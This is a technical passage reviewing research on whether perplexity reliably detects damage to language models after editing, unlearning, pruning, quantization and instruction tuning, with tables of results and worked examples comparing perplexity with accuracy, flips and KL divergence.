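Here C is a matrix that summarises the keys the layer normally receives. If the denominator is close to zero, the change in the weights is enormous. This should not happen if every k in the formula is the same, because the denominator is then positive. But *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024) reports that the official code used two different versions of the key. It also found that models represent the first token of a text unusually, so when the subject is a single token at the start of the prompt, the two versions can differ enough to bring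 the denominator close to zero. A simple fix prevented the collapses in all three models, though it remained unclear why particular edits had broken Llama 2 7B. *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) also released new code to prevent such collapses.

Perplexity still works as a warning sign on new examples. Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) built this check into *KnowledgeDebugger*, a tool for exploring edits, and tried it on GPT-2 XL. An edit that placed China in Antarctica multiplied the model's perplexity by 50. One that placed Sri Lanka south of Australia barely changed it, as expected for a subject of more than one token.

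A long series of edits causes a slower collapse. In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B with MEMIT. The model's scores on language-understanding tests held up for about 1,000 edits but had almost completely collapsed by the end. The researchers link this to gradual changes in the weight matrices' dominant directions, the few input-output patterns that contribute most to what each matrix does. Their remedy removes the part of each edit that would disturb those directions, and they tested it on up to 20,000 edits.

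The strongest evidence against using perplexity to measure the damage from editing comes from *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (Anand, 2026). Anand made 1,000 edits to the assistant Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then asked it about facts that the edits did not target. Each question came with three relevant documents (one correct, one outdated and one deliberately misleading), which makes the test harsher than ordinary use.

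| Version | Perplexity | MMLU (%) | Accuracy with documents (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 9.80 | 62.75 | 59.2 |
| MEMIT | 11.49 | 60.50 | 45.4 |
| LoRA, cautious settings | 28.96 | 62.75 | 47.1 |
| AlphaEdit | 30.70 | 27.50 | 2.9 |

MEMIT raised perplexity by 17 percent and LoRA almost tripled it, but the two edited models lost similar amounts of accuracy with documents. LoRA and AlphaEdit, a method designed to protect unrelated knowledge, produced nearly the same perplexity, but the LoRA model kept its MMLU score and the AlphaEdit model's score fell almost to the 25 percent expected from guessing. Edit success remained perfect throughout, and locality looked normal.

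The edited models' confidence also became less useful. Anand ranked decisions about which answer to believe by the model's confidence, then averaged the error rate over different cut-offs. MEMIT and LoRA each raised this average by about 0.10, while adding random noise of matching size to the weights raised it by only 0.005. Neither perplexity nor MMLU would have shown that the two edits did similar harm.

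Researchers still report perplexity after editing, but increasingly alongside other tests. *FisherEdit* (2026), for example, reports that perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 10.826 after 200 edits to 11.110 after 1,000. It also gives results on six tasks, including coding, science and instruction-following.

### A map of damage from unlearning

Perplexity is among the most common measures of a model's general quality after unlearning, according to *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025). *PreUnlearn* (Su, Shah and Le, 2026) measured perplexity separately on different kinds of text to see which topics unlearning harms.

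They grouped Wikipedia passages into ten topics by similarity of meaning and drew ten forget sets of 50 passages from each topic. They unlearned each of the 100 sets starting from the original model. They then divided each resulting model's perplexity by the original model's perplexity on three sets of passages: the forget set, other passages on the same topic, and passages on the other nine topics. The logarithm of this ratio is the rise in loss.

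The experiment tested three unlearning algorithms on two assistants, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The algorithms were gradient ascent; NPO, which treats the forget set as examples of rejected responses; and UNDIAL, which trains the model on an adjusted version of its own predictions. In all six combinations, the average perplexity ratio was highest on the forget set, lower on other text about the same topic and lowest on other topics. On the forget set, gradient ascent multiplied Qwen's perplexity by 12.85, while NPO and UNDIAL multiplied perplexity by 1.05 to 1.65 in either model. Su and colleagues attribute the difference to gradient ascent's lack of a retain set.

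They also tested every unlearned Llama on text from all ten topics and arranged the NPO and UNDIAL results in grids of unlearned topics against tested topics. In these grids, damage was greatest when the tested topic was the unlearned one. Unlearning some topics caused wider damage than unlearning others, and some topics were especially easy to damage. A developer could use such a grid to decide what to put in the retain set.

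A higher perplexity does not necessarily mean the model has lost knowledge. To check whether Llama had, the researchers wrote multiple-choice questions based on the passages and had it answer them without seeing the text, before and after gradient ascent.

| Text | Perplexity ratio | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Points lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forget set | 4.97 | 61.4 | 52.1 | 9.3 |
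| Same topic | 3.49 | 57.9 | 54.3 | 3.6 |
| Other topics | 2.31 | 59.0 | 56.2 | 2.9 |

Accuracy fell in the same order as the perplexity ratios. Su and colleagues caution that the result covers one model and one algorithm, so it does not validate perplexity in general. With only three levels, the two orders would also agree by chance one time in six.

The sizes of the changes in loss and accuracy match less well. The rise in loss is 0.41 nats larger on the same topic than on other topics, but the drop in accuracy is only 0.7 points larger. On the forget set, the rise in loss is a further 0.35 nats larger, and the drop in accuracy a further 5.7 points larger. The model still answered more than half of the questions about the text it was supposed to forget, although its perplexity on that text had risen fivefold. The map therefore shows where to look for damage better than it shows how much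 knowledge is gone.

The researchers also tried to predict the map before unlearning, using features of the texts such as their length and similarity. They could expect more damage on texts closer in meaning to the forget set. It is unclear how well the full predictor works. For UNDIAL, the paper reports rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.90 between predicted and actual damage across the two models, but elsewhere 0.59 for Llama under what it describes as the same test.

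### Unchanged perplexity beside lost knowledge

In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) compared perplexity with accuracy for twelve unlearning methods. They used each method to remove hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge from Llama 3.1 8B, then measured perplexity on the target text, related text that the model should keep, and general Wikipedia text. They measured accuracy on related knowledge with MMLU questions on virology, college biology and computer security. The table shows six of the methods, with accuracy losses as percentages of the original score.

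| Method | Perplexity ratio, target | Perplexity ratio, related text | Perplexity ratio, Wikipedia | Accuracy lost, target (%) | Accuracy lost, related (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RMU | 10⁴ | 10² | 1.0 | 48.4 | 27.9 |
| Adaptive-RMU | 10⁵ | 10⁵ | 1.0 | 53.9 | 49.2 |
| NPO | 10³¹ | 10³⁰ | 1.1 | 29.4 | 16.4 |
| SimNPO | 10³⁰ | 10²⁹ | 1.1 | 32.0 | 22.9 |
| DPO | 10³¹ | 10²⁸ | 1.0 | 9.3 | 6.6 |
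| Gradient ascent | 10⁷² | 10⁷⁰ | 10³ | 55.1 | 57.4 |

The first five models' perplexity on Wikipedia text barely changed, but they had lost between 6.6 and 49.2 percent of their accuracy on related subjects. Perplexity on the related text revealed a problem in every case.

Within each of those five models, both measures worsened at least as much on the target as on the related text. Between models, the size of the perplexity ratio is a poor guide to the drop in accuracy. DPO multiplied perplexity on related text by about 10²⁸ and reduced accuracy by 6.6 percent, while RMU multiplied perplexity by about 100 and reduced accuracy by 27.9 percent. One reason is that loss, unlike accuracy, can rise without limit. Also, a model can pass a multiple-choice test by scoring the right option above the others, even if it gives ordinary sentences on the subject a tiny probability.

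Perplexity can also rise without a loss of accuracy. A method called Obliviate raised it by about 70 percent on Wikipedia text, while accuracy stayed at the original model's level. Nor does high perplexity on the target prove that the knowledge is gone. After a modest amount of retraining, the RMU model regained 27 percentage points of accuracy on the target questions, and the Adaptive-RMU model regained 30.

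Evidence from editing and unlearning supports using perplexity to detect severe damage to a model, even an assistant, and to rank kinds of text by how much worse that model has become at predicting them. Unchanged perplexity is much weaker evidence that a model is undamaged. Su and colleagues note that a model can keep the same perplexity while changing which questions it answers correctly, which requests it refuses and how well its confidence matches its accuracy.

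## Pruned and quantized models with nearly unchanged perplexity

Developers compress a model to make it cheaper to run, and they want the smaller version to do everything the original did. Designers of compression methods usually use perplexity as evidence that it does, and perplexity often rises very little even when they remove a large share of a model's weights. Since 2023, several research groups have tested compressed models in other ways and found that some had lost facts or changed many of their answers while their perplexity stayed almost the same.

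### How compression works and why researchers score it with perplexity

Pruning removes some of a model's weights by setting them to zero, and the share removed is called the sparsity. The simplest method, magnitude pruning, removes the weights closest to zero. Wanda ranks weights by both their magnitude and the typical size of their inputs. SparseGPT estimates how much each removal would disturb a layer's output and adjusts the remaining weights to compensate. The zeros can fall anywhere or follow a fixed pattern, such as two in every four consecutive weights, which some chips can process faster.

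Quantization rounds each weight to one of a few values, such as 16 when each weight is stored in four bits. If a group of weights shares a step of 0.1, then weights of 0.31, −0.12 and 0.07 become the integers 3, −1 and 1, and the model computes with 0.3, −0.1 and 0.1. Round-to-nearest quantization does only this. GPTQ also runs a small sample of text, the calibration set, through the model and adjusts the weights so that each layer's output changes as little as possible.

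Perplexity suits work on pruning and quantization well because it lets researchers compare many sparsity levels and bit widths quickly. In theory, it should also rise when quantization damages a model. Rounding errors resemble random noise in the weights, and the curvature formula of Thede and colleagues implies that such noise usually raises the loss on text like the model's pretraining data.

### Facts lost at low sparsity

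*Compressing LLMs* (Jaiswal, Gan and colleagues, 2023), presented at ICLR in 2024, was an early and broad challenge to this practice. At the time, researchers were reporting that they could remove 50 to 60 percent of a model's weights, or store each weight in 3 or 4 bits, with a negligible rise in perplexity. Jaiswal and colleagues assembled existing tests into a collection called LLM-KICK and used it on Vicuna, a family of assistants built by fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA on conversations that users had shared.

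The researchers counted a compressed model as matching the original on a task if it lost no more than 5 percent of the original's score. Vicuna 7B scored 46.7 percent on MMLU, so a compressed version could lose about 2.3 points and still match. The table shows how far the researchers could prune the models when they could set any weight to zero, before the models stopped matching the originals.

| Task | Highest sparsity that still matched |
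| --- | --- |
| Factual questions answered from memory (FreebaseQA) | 20–25% |
| Conversation, judged by GPT-4 (MT-Bench) | about 25% |
| Multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 20–40% |
| Trivia questions with relevant documents supplied (TriviaQA) | about 40% (7B), about 50% (13B) |

Perplexity showed no significant change until sparsity reached 45 to 60 percent. A developer who relied on perplexity could have removed about twice as many weights as the model could lose before its factual knowledge declined. When the zeroed weights followed a fixed pattern, no pruned model matched the original on any task, and scores on the factual questions fell by at least half.

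The pruned models did much better when the prompt contained the information they needed. They could find an answer in a supplied document at sparsity levels where they could no longer recall facts reliably. They also summarised news articles well, according to GPT-4, although their summaries of long articles got worse at lower sparsity. This fits what perplexity measures, because most tokens in ordinary text follow from grammar and the preceding words, and a model that can still use its context predicts them well. Names and dates that it has to recall from memory contribute only a small part of the average.

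The researchers also compared pruned models with an unpruned model of about the same size. They used three methods to prune Vicuna 13B to 7 billion weights. The pruned models scored 31.7, 45.3 and 46.3 percent on MMLU, and the unpruned Vicuna 7B scored 46.7 percent, so pruning the larger model gave no advantage on this test.

LLM-KICK is stronger evidence that different abilities fail at different points than it is for any exact threshold. Jaiswal and colleagues set a fixed 5 percent limit for task scores but judged perplexity by the shape of the curves. They also tested only Vicuna models. They found that even 8-bit quantization lowered scores on factual questions by 8 to 10 percent, but this does not seem to hold generally, since later studies of other models found very little damage from the better 8-bit methods.

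### Flips and the cancellation of errors

An average can also stay the same while individual answers change. Dutta, Krishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, gave original and compressed models the same questions and counted flips, which are answers that changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. They did not count changes from one wrong answer to another. Including those would have raised the flip rates on multiple-choice tests by 20 to 40 percent.

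The first experiments applied six quantization schemes to Llama 2 and Yi assistants with 6 to 70 billion parameters. Across seven tests, accuracy changed by no more than about 2 percent, but up to 13.6 percent of the answers flipped. Only GPTQ with 8-bit weights kept flips low, at around 1 percent. The models always gave their most probable answer, so random sampling cannot explain the changes.

Flips were more frequent in tasks that require several written steps. Quantization with the bitsandbytes library flipped 10 to 25 percent of the answers on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 2 to 4 percent on trivia questions. Pruning also caused flips. As the researchers removed more of Llama 2 13B's weights with Wanda, flips rose steadily, while MMLU accuracy barely changed at first.

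Dutta and colleagues added random noise to the weights of Llama 3 8B to test whether flips are specific to compression. On GSM8K, accuracy went from 49.39 to 48.97 percent, and 8.23 percent of the answers flipped. These figures imply that about 4.3 percent of all answers went from right to wrong and 3.9 percent from wrong to right. On a school science test, accuracy rose slightly, from 53.24 to 53.49 percent, and 6.05 percent of the answers flipped. The noise could not have taught the model anything, so an answer that becomes right after compression does not necessarily show improvement.

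The close balance between gains and losses is surprising because, on a question with four options, a right answer can change to any of three wrong ones, but a wrong answer can change to only one right one. Dutta and colleagues explain the balance by the model's margin, the gap in probability between its two most probable options. Small disturbances mostly change answers with small margins, and wrong answers tend to have smaller margins than right ones.

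Suppose a model answers 500 of 1,000 questions correctly. After compression, it gets 20 of those 500 (4 percent) wrong. It also changes its answers to 50 of the 500 questions it had missed (10 percent), and 20 of the new answers are correct. Accuracy is still 50 percent, although 40 answers have switched between right and wrong and another 30 have changed from one wrong answer to another.

Perplexity can stay the same for a similar reason. Take two yes-or-no questions and a model that picks the more probable answer:

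| | Right answer's probability before | Right answer's probability after | Model's answer before | Model's answer after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Question 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | Right | Wrong |
| Question 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | Wrong | Right |

Suppose a model answers two questions with two options each, and gives the correct options probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. After compression, those probabilities are 0.4 and 0.6. Both of the model's answers have changed, but accuracy is still 50 percent and the loss is still −½ · (log 0.6 + log 0.4) = 0.714, which gives a perplexity of 2.04.

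Dutta and colleagues plotted how four quantization schemes changed each token's log-probability on Wikipedia text. The changes looked like symmetric noise around the original values, and such noise cancels out in an average. They caution that this description only approximates what compression does, but it fits the llama.cpp figures for light quantization.

### Do flips matter?

A user might not care if a compressed model gains as many right answers as it loses. Dutta and colleagues checked whether models with more flips also wrote worse answers. They used MT-Bench, which has 80 questions with a follow-up each, and had GPT-4 grade the responses out of 10. Across the compressed models, the rank correlation with MT-Bench results was −0.75 for flips on MMLU but only 0.36 for MMLU accuracy. Llama 2 70B scored 7.43 before compression and between 6.80 and 7.23 after it, depending on the compression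 scheme.

The link was clear only for the larger models. Llama 2 13B scored 6.52 originally and 6.86 after one kind of 8-bit quantization, an apparent improvement that the researchers attributed to errors in GPT-4's grading. Random errors of that size could also explain some of the losses in other models.

The researchers also read responses from Llama 2 70B and its 8-bit and 4-bit versions. On a physics problem about a satellite's orbit, only the original model gave the answer they considered correct. The two quantized versions gave different wrong answers and justified them with false physics. The 4-bit version also ignored an instruction to begin a story with a given sentence. Both versions had scored within about 1 percentage point of the original on MMLU. But the ten published examples come from about 30 questions on which the researchers had noticed problems, so they show what kinds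 of damage occur but are weak evidence of how often it occurs.

Dutta and colleagues treat flips as a warning that a model has changed, though the change may or may not matter for a particular use. They accept that accuracy may be enough if the test closely resembles the intended use.

### KL divergence as a score for compressed models

A developer who replaces a model with a compressed copy usually wants the same behaviour at a lower cost, so Dutta and colleagues argue for measuring the distance between the two models as well as how capable each one is. They recommend flips for questions with known answers and KL divergence for text in general. In the two-question example, the KL divergence is 0.6 · log(0.6/0.4) + 0.4 · log(0.4/0.6) = 0.081 for each question, and because both values are positive, they cannot cancel.

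KL divergence requires no answer key, but the tester needs the probabilities from both models. On MMLU, its rank correlation with flips was 0.98 across the quantized models. It does not count flips, though. If the probability of a right answer falls from 0.9 to 0.7, the divergence is 0.116, higher than in the example, but the model's answer stays the same.

Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, worked out how the two are related, using 802 compressed or deliberately disturbed copies of 19 open models and five collections of text. At each position, Felicio checked whether the model's most probable next token had changed. This criterion is broader than a flip as defined above because it does not depend on a right answer.

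For one model on one collection, the share of changed tokens grew roughly with the square root of the KL divergence. This is because a small disturbance of size ε shifts the gap between the two leading tokens in proportion to ε, while the divergence grows with ε². Halving the divergence therefore removes only about 30 percent of the changes.

The square root also makes scores from different texts hard to compare, because testers average the divergence over all tokens. Suppose ten tokens each have a divergence of 0.01. Their square roots add up to 1. If one token has a divergence of 0.1 and the other nine have none, the average is the same, but the square roots add up to 0.32. We would therefore expect about three times as many changed tokens in the first case. Mathematical solutions resemble the second case because most of their tokens are nearly certain, while in ordinary prose the uncertainty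 is more spread out.

Felicio looked at pairs of copies whose rates of changed tokens differed by at least 10 percent. When both copies came from the same model and were tested on the same collection, the one with the lower KL divergence had more changed tokens in only 0.2 percent of pairs. Across different models and collections, this happened in 10.8 percent. A different measure, total variation, reduced that figure to 1.3 percent:

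> total variation = ½ · Σ |p(x) − q(x)|

Here p and q are the original's and the copy's probabilities for each possible next token x. Averaged over a text, total variation was close to the share of tokens that changed, with a median ratio of 1.05 between the two. This pattern appears in real models but isn't mathematically guaranteed. In the two-question example, both answers change although total variation is only 0.2.

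The same study gives strong evidence against treating any such distance as a measure of harm. Felicio compared two pruned versions of Gemma 3 4B with the same KL divergence on GSM8K, 0.10 nats, and nearly the same share of changed tokens. Magnitude pruning had lowered the model's accuracy by 33.3 points, while Wanda had raised it by 4.8 points. A small distance is good evidence that a compressed copy behaves like the original on that kind of text, but when the distance is larger, the tester still has to find out what changed.

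### Where perplexity follows accuracy

Perplexity tracks accuracy more closely on some tests than on others. Xu (2026), in *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics*, measured both for compressed Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The strength of the correlation was 0.77 on HellaSwag, where a model picks the most sensible ending for a passage, and 0.75 on PIQA, which tests common sense about physical objects. It was 0.68 and 0.62 on two sets of science questions, 0.45 on WinoGrande, which tests what an ambiguous word refers to, and 0.20 on BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions. A straight-line fit to perplexity would therefore account for about 59 percent of the variation in accuracy on HellaSwag and 4 percent on BoolQ.

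Xu's explanation is that perplexity depends on how much probability the right text receives, while accuracy depends only on whether the right option ranks first. Suppose a model gives the right ending of a passage a probability of 0.020 and the wrong one 0.010. If compression halves both, the loss on the right ending rises by 0.69 nats, but the model still chooses the right ending. If the right ending instead falls to 0.014 and the wrong one rises to 0.015, the loss rises by only 0.36 nats, but the model now chooses the wrong ending.

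A test's format may affect how closely its scores track perplexity. HellaSwag scores whole endings, so the model's choice depends on many token probabilities, much like perplexity, while BoolQ scores a single token. WinoGrande excludes questions that a model could answer from superficial patterns in the wording, which weakens the connection with fluency. These explanations are plausible, but BoolQ is the only one of the six tests that scores a single token, so the comparison can't separate the effect of scoring from BoolQ's other features. Xu also studied only low-rank compression, which replaces a large weight matrix with the product of two smaller ones, so the exact figures may not apply to pruning or quantization.

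In *Damage Predicts Recovery*, Ye, Hazra and colleagues (2026) tested pruning and quantization on ten financial tasks. The table shows their results for the assistant version of Llama 3.1 8B. The classification tasks include judging the sentiment of a sentence about a company. Most of the numerical tasks require the model to find figures in a report and calculate with them. AWQ and SmoothQuant are quantization methods that use calibration text to set scaling factors.

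| Method | Perplexity | Points lost, classification | Points lost, numerical questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 7.22 | – | – |
| SmoothQuant, 8-bit | 7.33 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 7.49 | 0.7 | 5.5 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 7.62 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Round-to-nearest, 4-bit | 7.96 | 3.7 | 5.1 |
| SparseGPT, 50% sparsity | 9.57 | 13.6 | 18.3 |
| Wanda, four of every eight weights | 18.17 | 18.9 | 40.8 |

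The six methods rank in the same order by perplexity as by how much they lost on classification. GPTQ raised perplexity by less than 4 percent and ranked ahead of AWQ, but it lost more than three times as many points on numerical questions. A developer choosing between the two by perplexity would have picked the worse one for calculations.

Perplexity tracks task performance better in the rest of the table. The two pruned models had by far the highest perplexity and did worst on both kinds of task. At 50 percent sparsity, SparseGPT raised perplexity by a third, which is not negligible.

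The measured perplexity may understate the damage from GPTQ. Ye and colleagues used Wikipedia text both to calibrate the methods and to measure perplexity. GPTQ uses the calibration text to adjust the weights, so it may have preserved the prediction of such text better than other abilities. The calibration text did affect pruning. Calibrating SparseGPT on examples of the financial tasks instead recovered 8.6 of the 18.3 points it had lost on numerical questions. Switching from Wikipedia to general web text brought no consistent gain.

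The two kinds of task were also scored differently. For classification, the researchers compared the probabilities of fixed labels, while for numerical questions the model had to write out an answer of up to 2,048 tokens. The original models reached that limit on fewer than 4 percent of questions, but the most damaged pruned model reached it on about 45 percent, usually because it repeated itself or drifted off the subject. Some of the decline on numerical questions therefore comes from failing to finish an answer. Perplexity doesn't test whether a model can finish, because the tester supplies the text and decides where it ends.

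### Rare words and the size of the warning

A rise in perplexity can also mean very different things in different models. In *Saying, Not Knowing*, Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak (2026) tested 27 models, in the quantized form people download, on 429 rare English words such as "recondite". They asked each model to define every word and, separately, to write sentences containing it.

Granite 4.0 1B, a small model from IBM, correctly defined 84 percent of the words before quantization and 48 percent after quantization to under 3 bits per weight. The quantized version still included the supplied word in its sentences about as often as the original did. The original correctly defined "dirge" as a mournful song. The quantized version answered that "dirge" was not a recognised English word, but when asked to use it, wrote "We decided to take a dirge through Europe".

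The researchers measured perplexity on Wikipedia text for nine of the quantized models. The table shows eight of them at the strongest compression. The last column gives the percentage drop in the number of correct definitions.

| Model | Perplexity multiplied by | Definitions lost (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Granite 4.0 7B | 1.18 | −1.3 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 1.26 | 20.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.45 | 3.6 |
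| Granite 4.0 1B | 1.48 | 43.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.94 | 43.6 |
| LFM2.5 1.2B | 2.38 | 49.0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 2.45 | 66.6 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 2,400 | 100.0 |

Across the nine models, perplexity had a rank correlation of 0.96 with lost definitions, and it clearly showed the failure of Qwen2.5 3B, which produced only meaningless characters. But with nearly the same rise in perplexity, Qwen2.5 7B lost 3.6 percent of definitions and Granite 4.0 1B lost 43.6 percent. A developer therefore could not rely on a general limit, such as a 40 percent rise in perplexity, because it would not correspond to the same vocabulary loss in every model.

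Losses were largest for rare words, which contribute little to perplexity on ordinary text. Granite 4.0 1B lost only 12 percent of its definitions of common words, which could have been due to chance. Milder compression did much less damage. In the standard 4-bit format, no model with at least a billion parameters lost a significant number of definitions.

### A theorem about confident models

These experiments don't show whether better models or larger samples would solve the problem. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, proved that part of the problem follows from how transformers work. Their theorem concerns the simple task of copying a string of zeros and ones.

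It makes four main assumptions. The model is a decoder-only transformer, the usual design for language models. It represents the positions of tokens in a "compact" way, a technical condition that most current methods meet. It always outputs the more probable bit, and no probability it gives can fall below some tiny fixed value. Now take an endless string of bits, and suppose that the model correctly copies its first N bits for every N, giving each correct bit a probability of at least 1 − γ, where γ is less than ½. Then for any ε above zero and every large enough N, there is another string of N bits that the model copies wrongly, although its loss on that string satisfies

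> L < −log(1 − γ) + ε

If the model is completely certain of the string it copies correctly, γ is zero. As the wrongly copied strings get longer, the loss on them then approaches zero and their perplexity approaches 1, the score for perfect prediction.

The proof relies on an earlier result that such transformers make almost the same predictions for two long inputs of equal length if the inputs end in the same symbol and differ in a small enough fraction of their positions. So if one bit changes in a long string that the model copies correctly, the model still outputs the original string and gets the changed bit wrong. That mistake adds a large loss at one position, but the perplexity calculation divides it by N.

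For example, suppose the model gives every bit it outputs a probability of 0.99. Its average loss on the string it copies correctly is 0.0101 nats per bit. On the changed string, it gives the true value of one bit a probability of 0.01, so the loss on that bit is 4.6 nats. With 1,000 bits, the average loss is 0.0146 and perplexity rises from 1.010 to 1.015. With 10,000 bits, the average loss is 0.0105 and perplexity is less than 1.011.

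Veličković and colleagues observed this pattern in a small transformer that they trained to copy, and more noisily in Gemma 3 4B. They compared strings of only 0s with strings that ended in a single 1. As the strings got longer, the probability of copying the final 1 collapsed, while the losses on the two kinds of string moved closer together.

The theorem compares one model's results on two inputs, not two models. An original and its compressed copy would both have such strings if both met its conditions. The theorem doesn't imply that compression creates more of them, or that two versions with the same perplexity will differ in accuracy. It guarantees only that some failures of this kind exist, not that they are common in ordinary text. It does show that a very low perplexity on a long text doesn't prove the model got every token right. Averaging can also hide a single new error in a compressed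 copy, whether or not the theorem applies.

The paper's analysis of confidence bears more directly on comparing two versions of a model. Suppose that a model answers questions with two options and always gives its chosen answer the probability c. If a is its accuracy, its loss is

> L = −a · log c − (1 − a) · log(1 − c)

An original model that is right 85 percent of the time with a confidence of 0.99 has a loss of 0.70 and a perplexity of 2.01. If compression lowers its accuracy to 80 percent and its confidence to 0.80, its loss falls to 0.50 and its perplexity to 1.65. Perplexity improves even though accuracy drops, because the original model's confident errors added heavily to its loss.

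Real models are not equally confident about every answer, so Veličković and colleagues also looked for this effect in training. They trained a transformer to tell whether a string of up to 16 bits contains an odd number of ones, and saved a version every 100 steps. On new strings of the same lengths, versions with lower perplexity were nearly always more accurate, with a correlation of −0.94. On strings of 128 bits, the correlation was positive, and the most accurate version had one of the worst perplexities. The experiment compared stages of training rather than compressed copies, so it doesn't show how often compression has this effect. It does suggest that testers should be most careful with perplexity when the compressed model will handle inputs unlike its training data.

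## Instruction-tuned models: what is lost and what only seems lost

Developers who prune or quantize a model want it to behave as it did before, so a rise in perplexity is a bad sign. Instruction tuning, however, is meant to change how the model continues a text. A base model given a question may continue with five more questions, as a web page might, while an assistant should answer it. Learning to answer tends to lower the probability of continuations that are common on the web, which raises perplexity on web text. The rise may reflect this intended change, a loss of ability, or both, and it is impossible to tell which from perplexity alone.

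### A rise that may be harmless

During fine-tuning, the perplexity of the assistant described in *LIMA* (2023) rose on 2,000 held-out examples from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site. Rising perplexity normally means a model is overfitting, but ChatGPT's ratings of the assistant's responses rose too. The researchers therefore chose the best version by hand, using 50 examples. *FineInstructions* (2026) pretrains models only on pairs of instructions and answers. The researchers deliberately left perplexity out of their evaluation, conceding that ordinary pretraining would probably score better on it.

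*Less Loss, Fixed Weights* (Yang, 2026) measured the rise for 14 pairs of original and further-trained models on about a million tokens of web text. The table shows eight of the pairs, and its last column gives the share of the rise that a simple correction removed.

| Further-trained model | Rise in loss (nats) | Perplexity multiplied by | Removed by correction (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo 2 7B, after supervised fine-tuning | 0.165 | 1.18 | 17.5 |
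| OLMo 2 7B, after preference training | 0.329 | 1.39 | 33.5 |
| OLMo 2 7B Instruct (final) | 0.354 | 1.42 | 35.9 |
| OLMo 2 1B Instruct (final) | 0.423 | 1.53 | 23.4 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B Instruct | 0.114 | 1.12 | 3.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 0.050 | 1.05 | 28.8 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct | 0.028 | 1.03 | 5.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Math | 0.485 | 1.62 | 1.3 |

The correction changes the score z that the model gives to each possible next token v:

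> corrected score = z(v) / T + b(v)

A temperature T above 1 makes the model less confident everywhere, and b(v) raises or lowers a token's score by the same amount in every context. If instruction tuning had only made the model overconfident or biased it towards certain words, this correction would undo the whole rise. Yang also fitted the correction to the base model and counted only how much more it helped the tuned model. By that measure, it never removed more than 36 percent of the rise, and b(v) alone removed less than 10 percent.

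The part of the rise that the correction removes may not be harmless either. When Yang damaged a small simulated model with random noise, the same kind of correction removed 29 percent of the rise. The table also can't show which family lost more, because the web text came from OLMo 2's pretraining data, nobody outside Qwen's developer knows whether Qwen saw it, and the families use different tokenizers. But within OLMo 2 7B, fine-tuning and then preference training accounted for most of the rise, in about equal parts, and its developers intended both as improvements.

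A model can get better at a task while its probabilities get worse. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of six models on MMLU. With the same plain prompt, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 62.8 to 68.8 percent after tuning, but its Brier score worsened from 0.171 to 0.189. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability given to an answer and its correctness, counted as 1 if right and 0 if wrong. All six models became more accurate and gave worse probabilities. Perplexity depends on the probabilities, so it can worsen in a model that answers more questions correctly. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025), however, reports losses as well as gains on knowledge questions.

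The ambiguity remains when someone compresses the finished assistant. Instruction tuning moves the model away from the point where its loss on pretraining text is lowest, so rounding the weights may happen to move it back toward that point and lower its perplexity. *REAL-Q* (2026), which proposes a quantization method, therefore does not treat a rise or fall in an assistant's perplexity as evidence of quality. It uses KL divergence from the original assistant as its main measure.

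### The chat format and the choice of test text

An assistant normally receives a conversation in a chat template, a fixed layout that marks where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. A tester can measure the assistant's perplexity on plain documents without a template, on whole conversations, or only on the assistant's turns.

Plain documents mostly test behaviour learned in pretraining, which an assistant can keep alongside its new behaviour. Marek and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct only the marker that opened each pretraining document, with no chat template or request. Its outputs included the title of a clinical trial, an essay on the history of Cinderella and the opening lines of a Python program, but no greeting or offer of help. Good predictions on plain documents are therefore weak evidence about what the model does once the chat markers appear.

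In one experiment, training lowered a model's loss on documents, but its score on questions about them fell almost to zero. *IKnow* (Zhang, Mai and Flek, 2025) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on news articles as plain text, then asked it questions about them and scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how much of its wording matched a reference answer. The model scored 34.71 before the training and 0.2 after it. The researchers also turned the same articles into requests with responses, such as a request to fill in a missing phrase. After training on those, the model scored between 35.5 and 36.8. They had chosen learning rates at which the training loss fell, so the loss did not reveal the drop to 0.2.

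The collapse happened in only one setting, and the researchers ran each setting only once. The same model kept its score on questions about scientific papers, where it had trained on 7,000 sentences instead of 160,000. On the news articles, Qwen3-1.7B was unaffected, and so was Llama when trained with LoRA. But *The Future of Facts* (2026) reports a similar problem. Teaching facts to instruction-tuned models without a chat template badly damaged their instruction-following, and the researchers then wrapped every training sentence as a user's message.

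Scoring whole conversations has a different drawback. The user's message is often much longer than the reply, so averaging over both can understate how much the model's replies have changed. Suppose a prompt has 900 tokens with a KL divergence of 0.01 each, and the response has 100 tokens with 0.20 each. The average over the conversation is 0.029, about a seventh of the average over the response. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (2026), a study of measures for quantized models, therefore keeps the prompt in the context but averages the divergence over the response tokens only.

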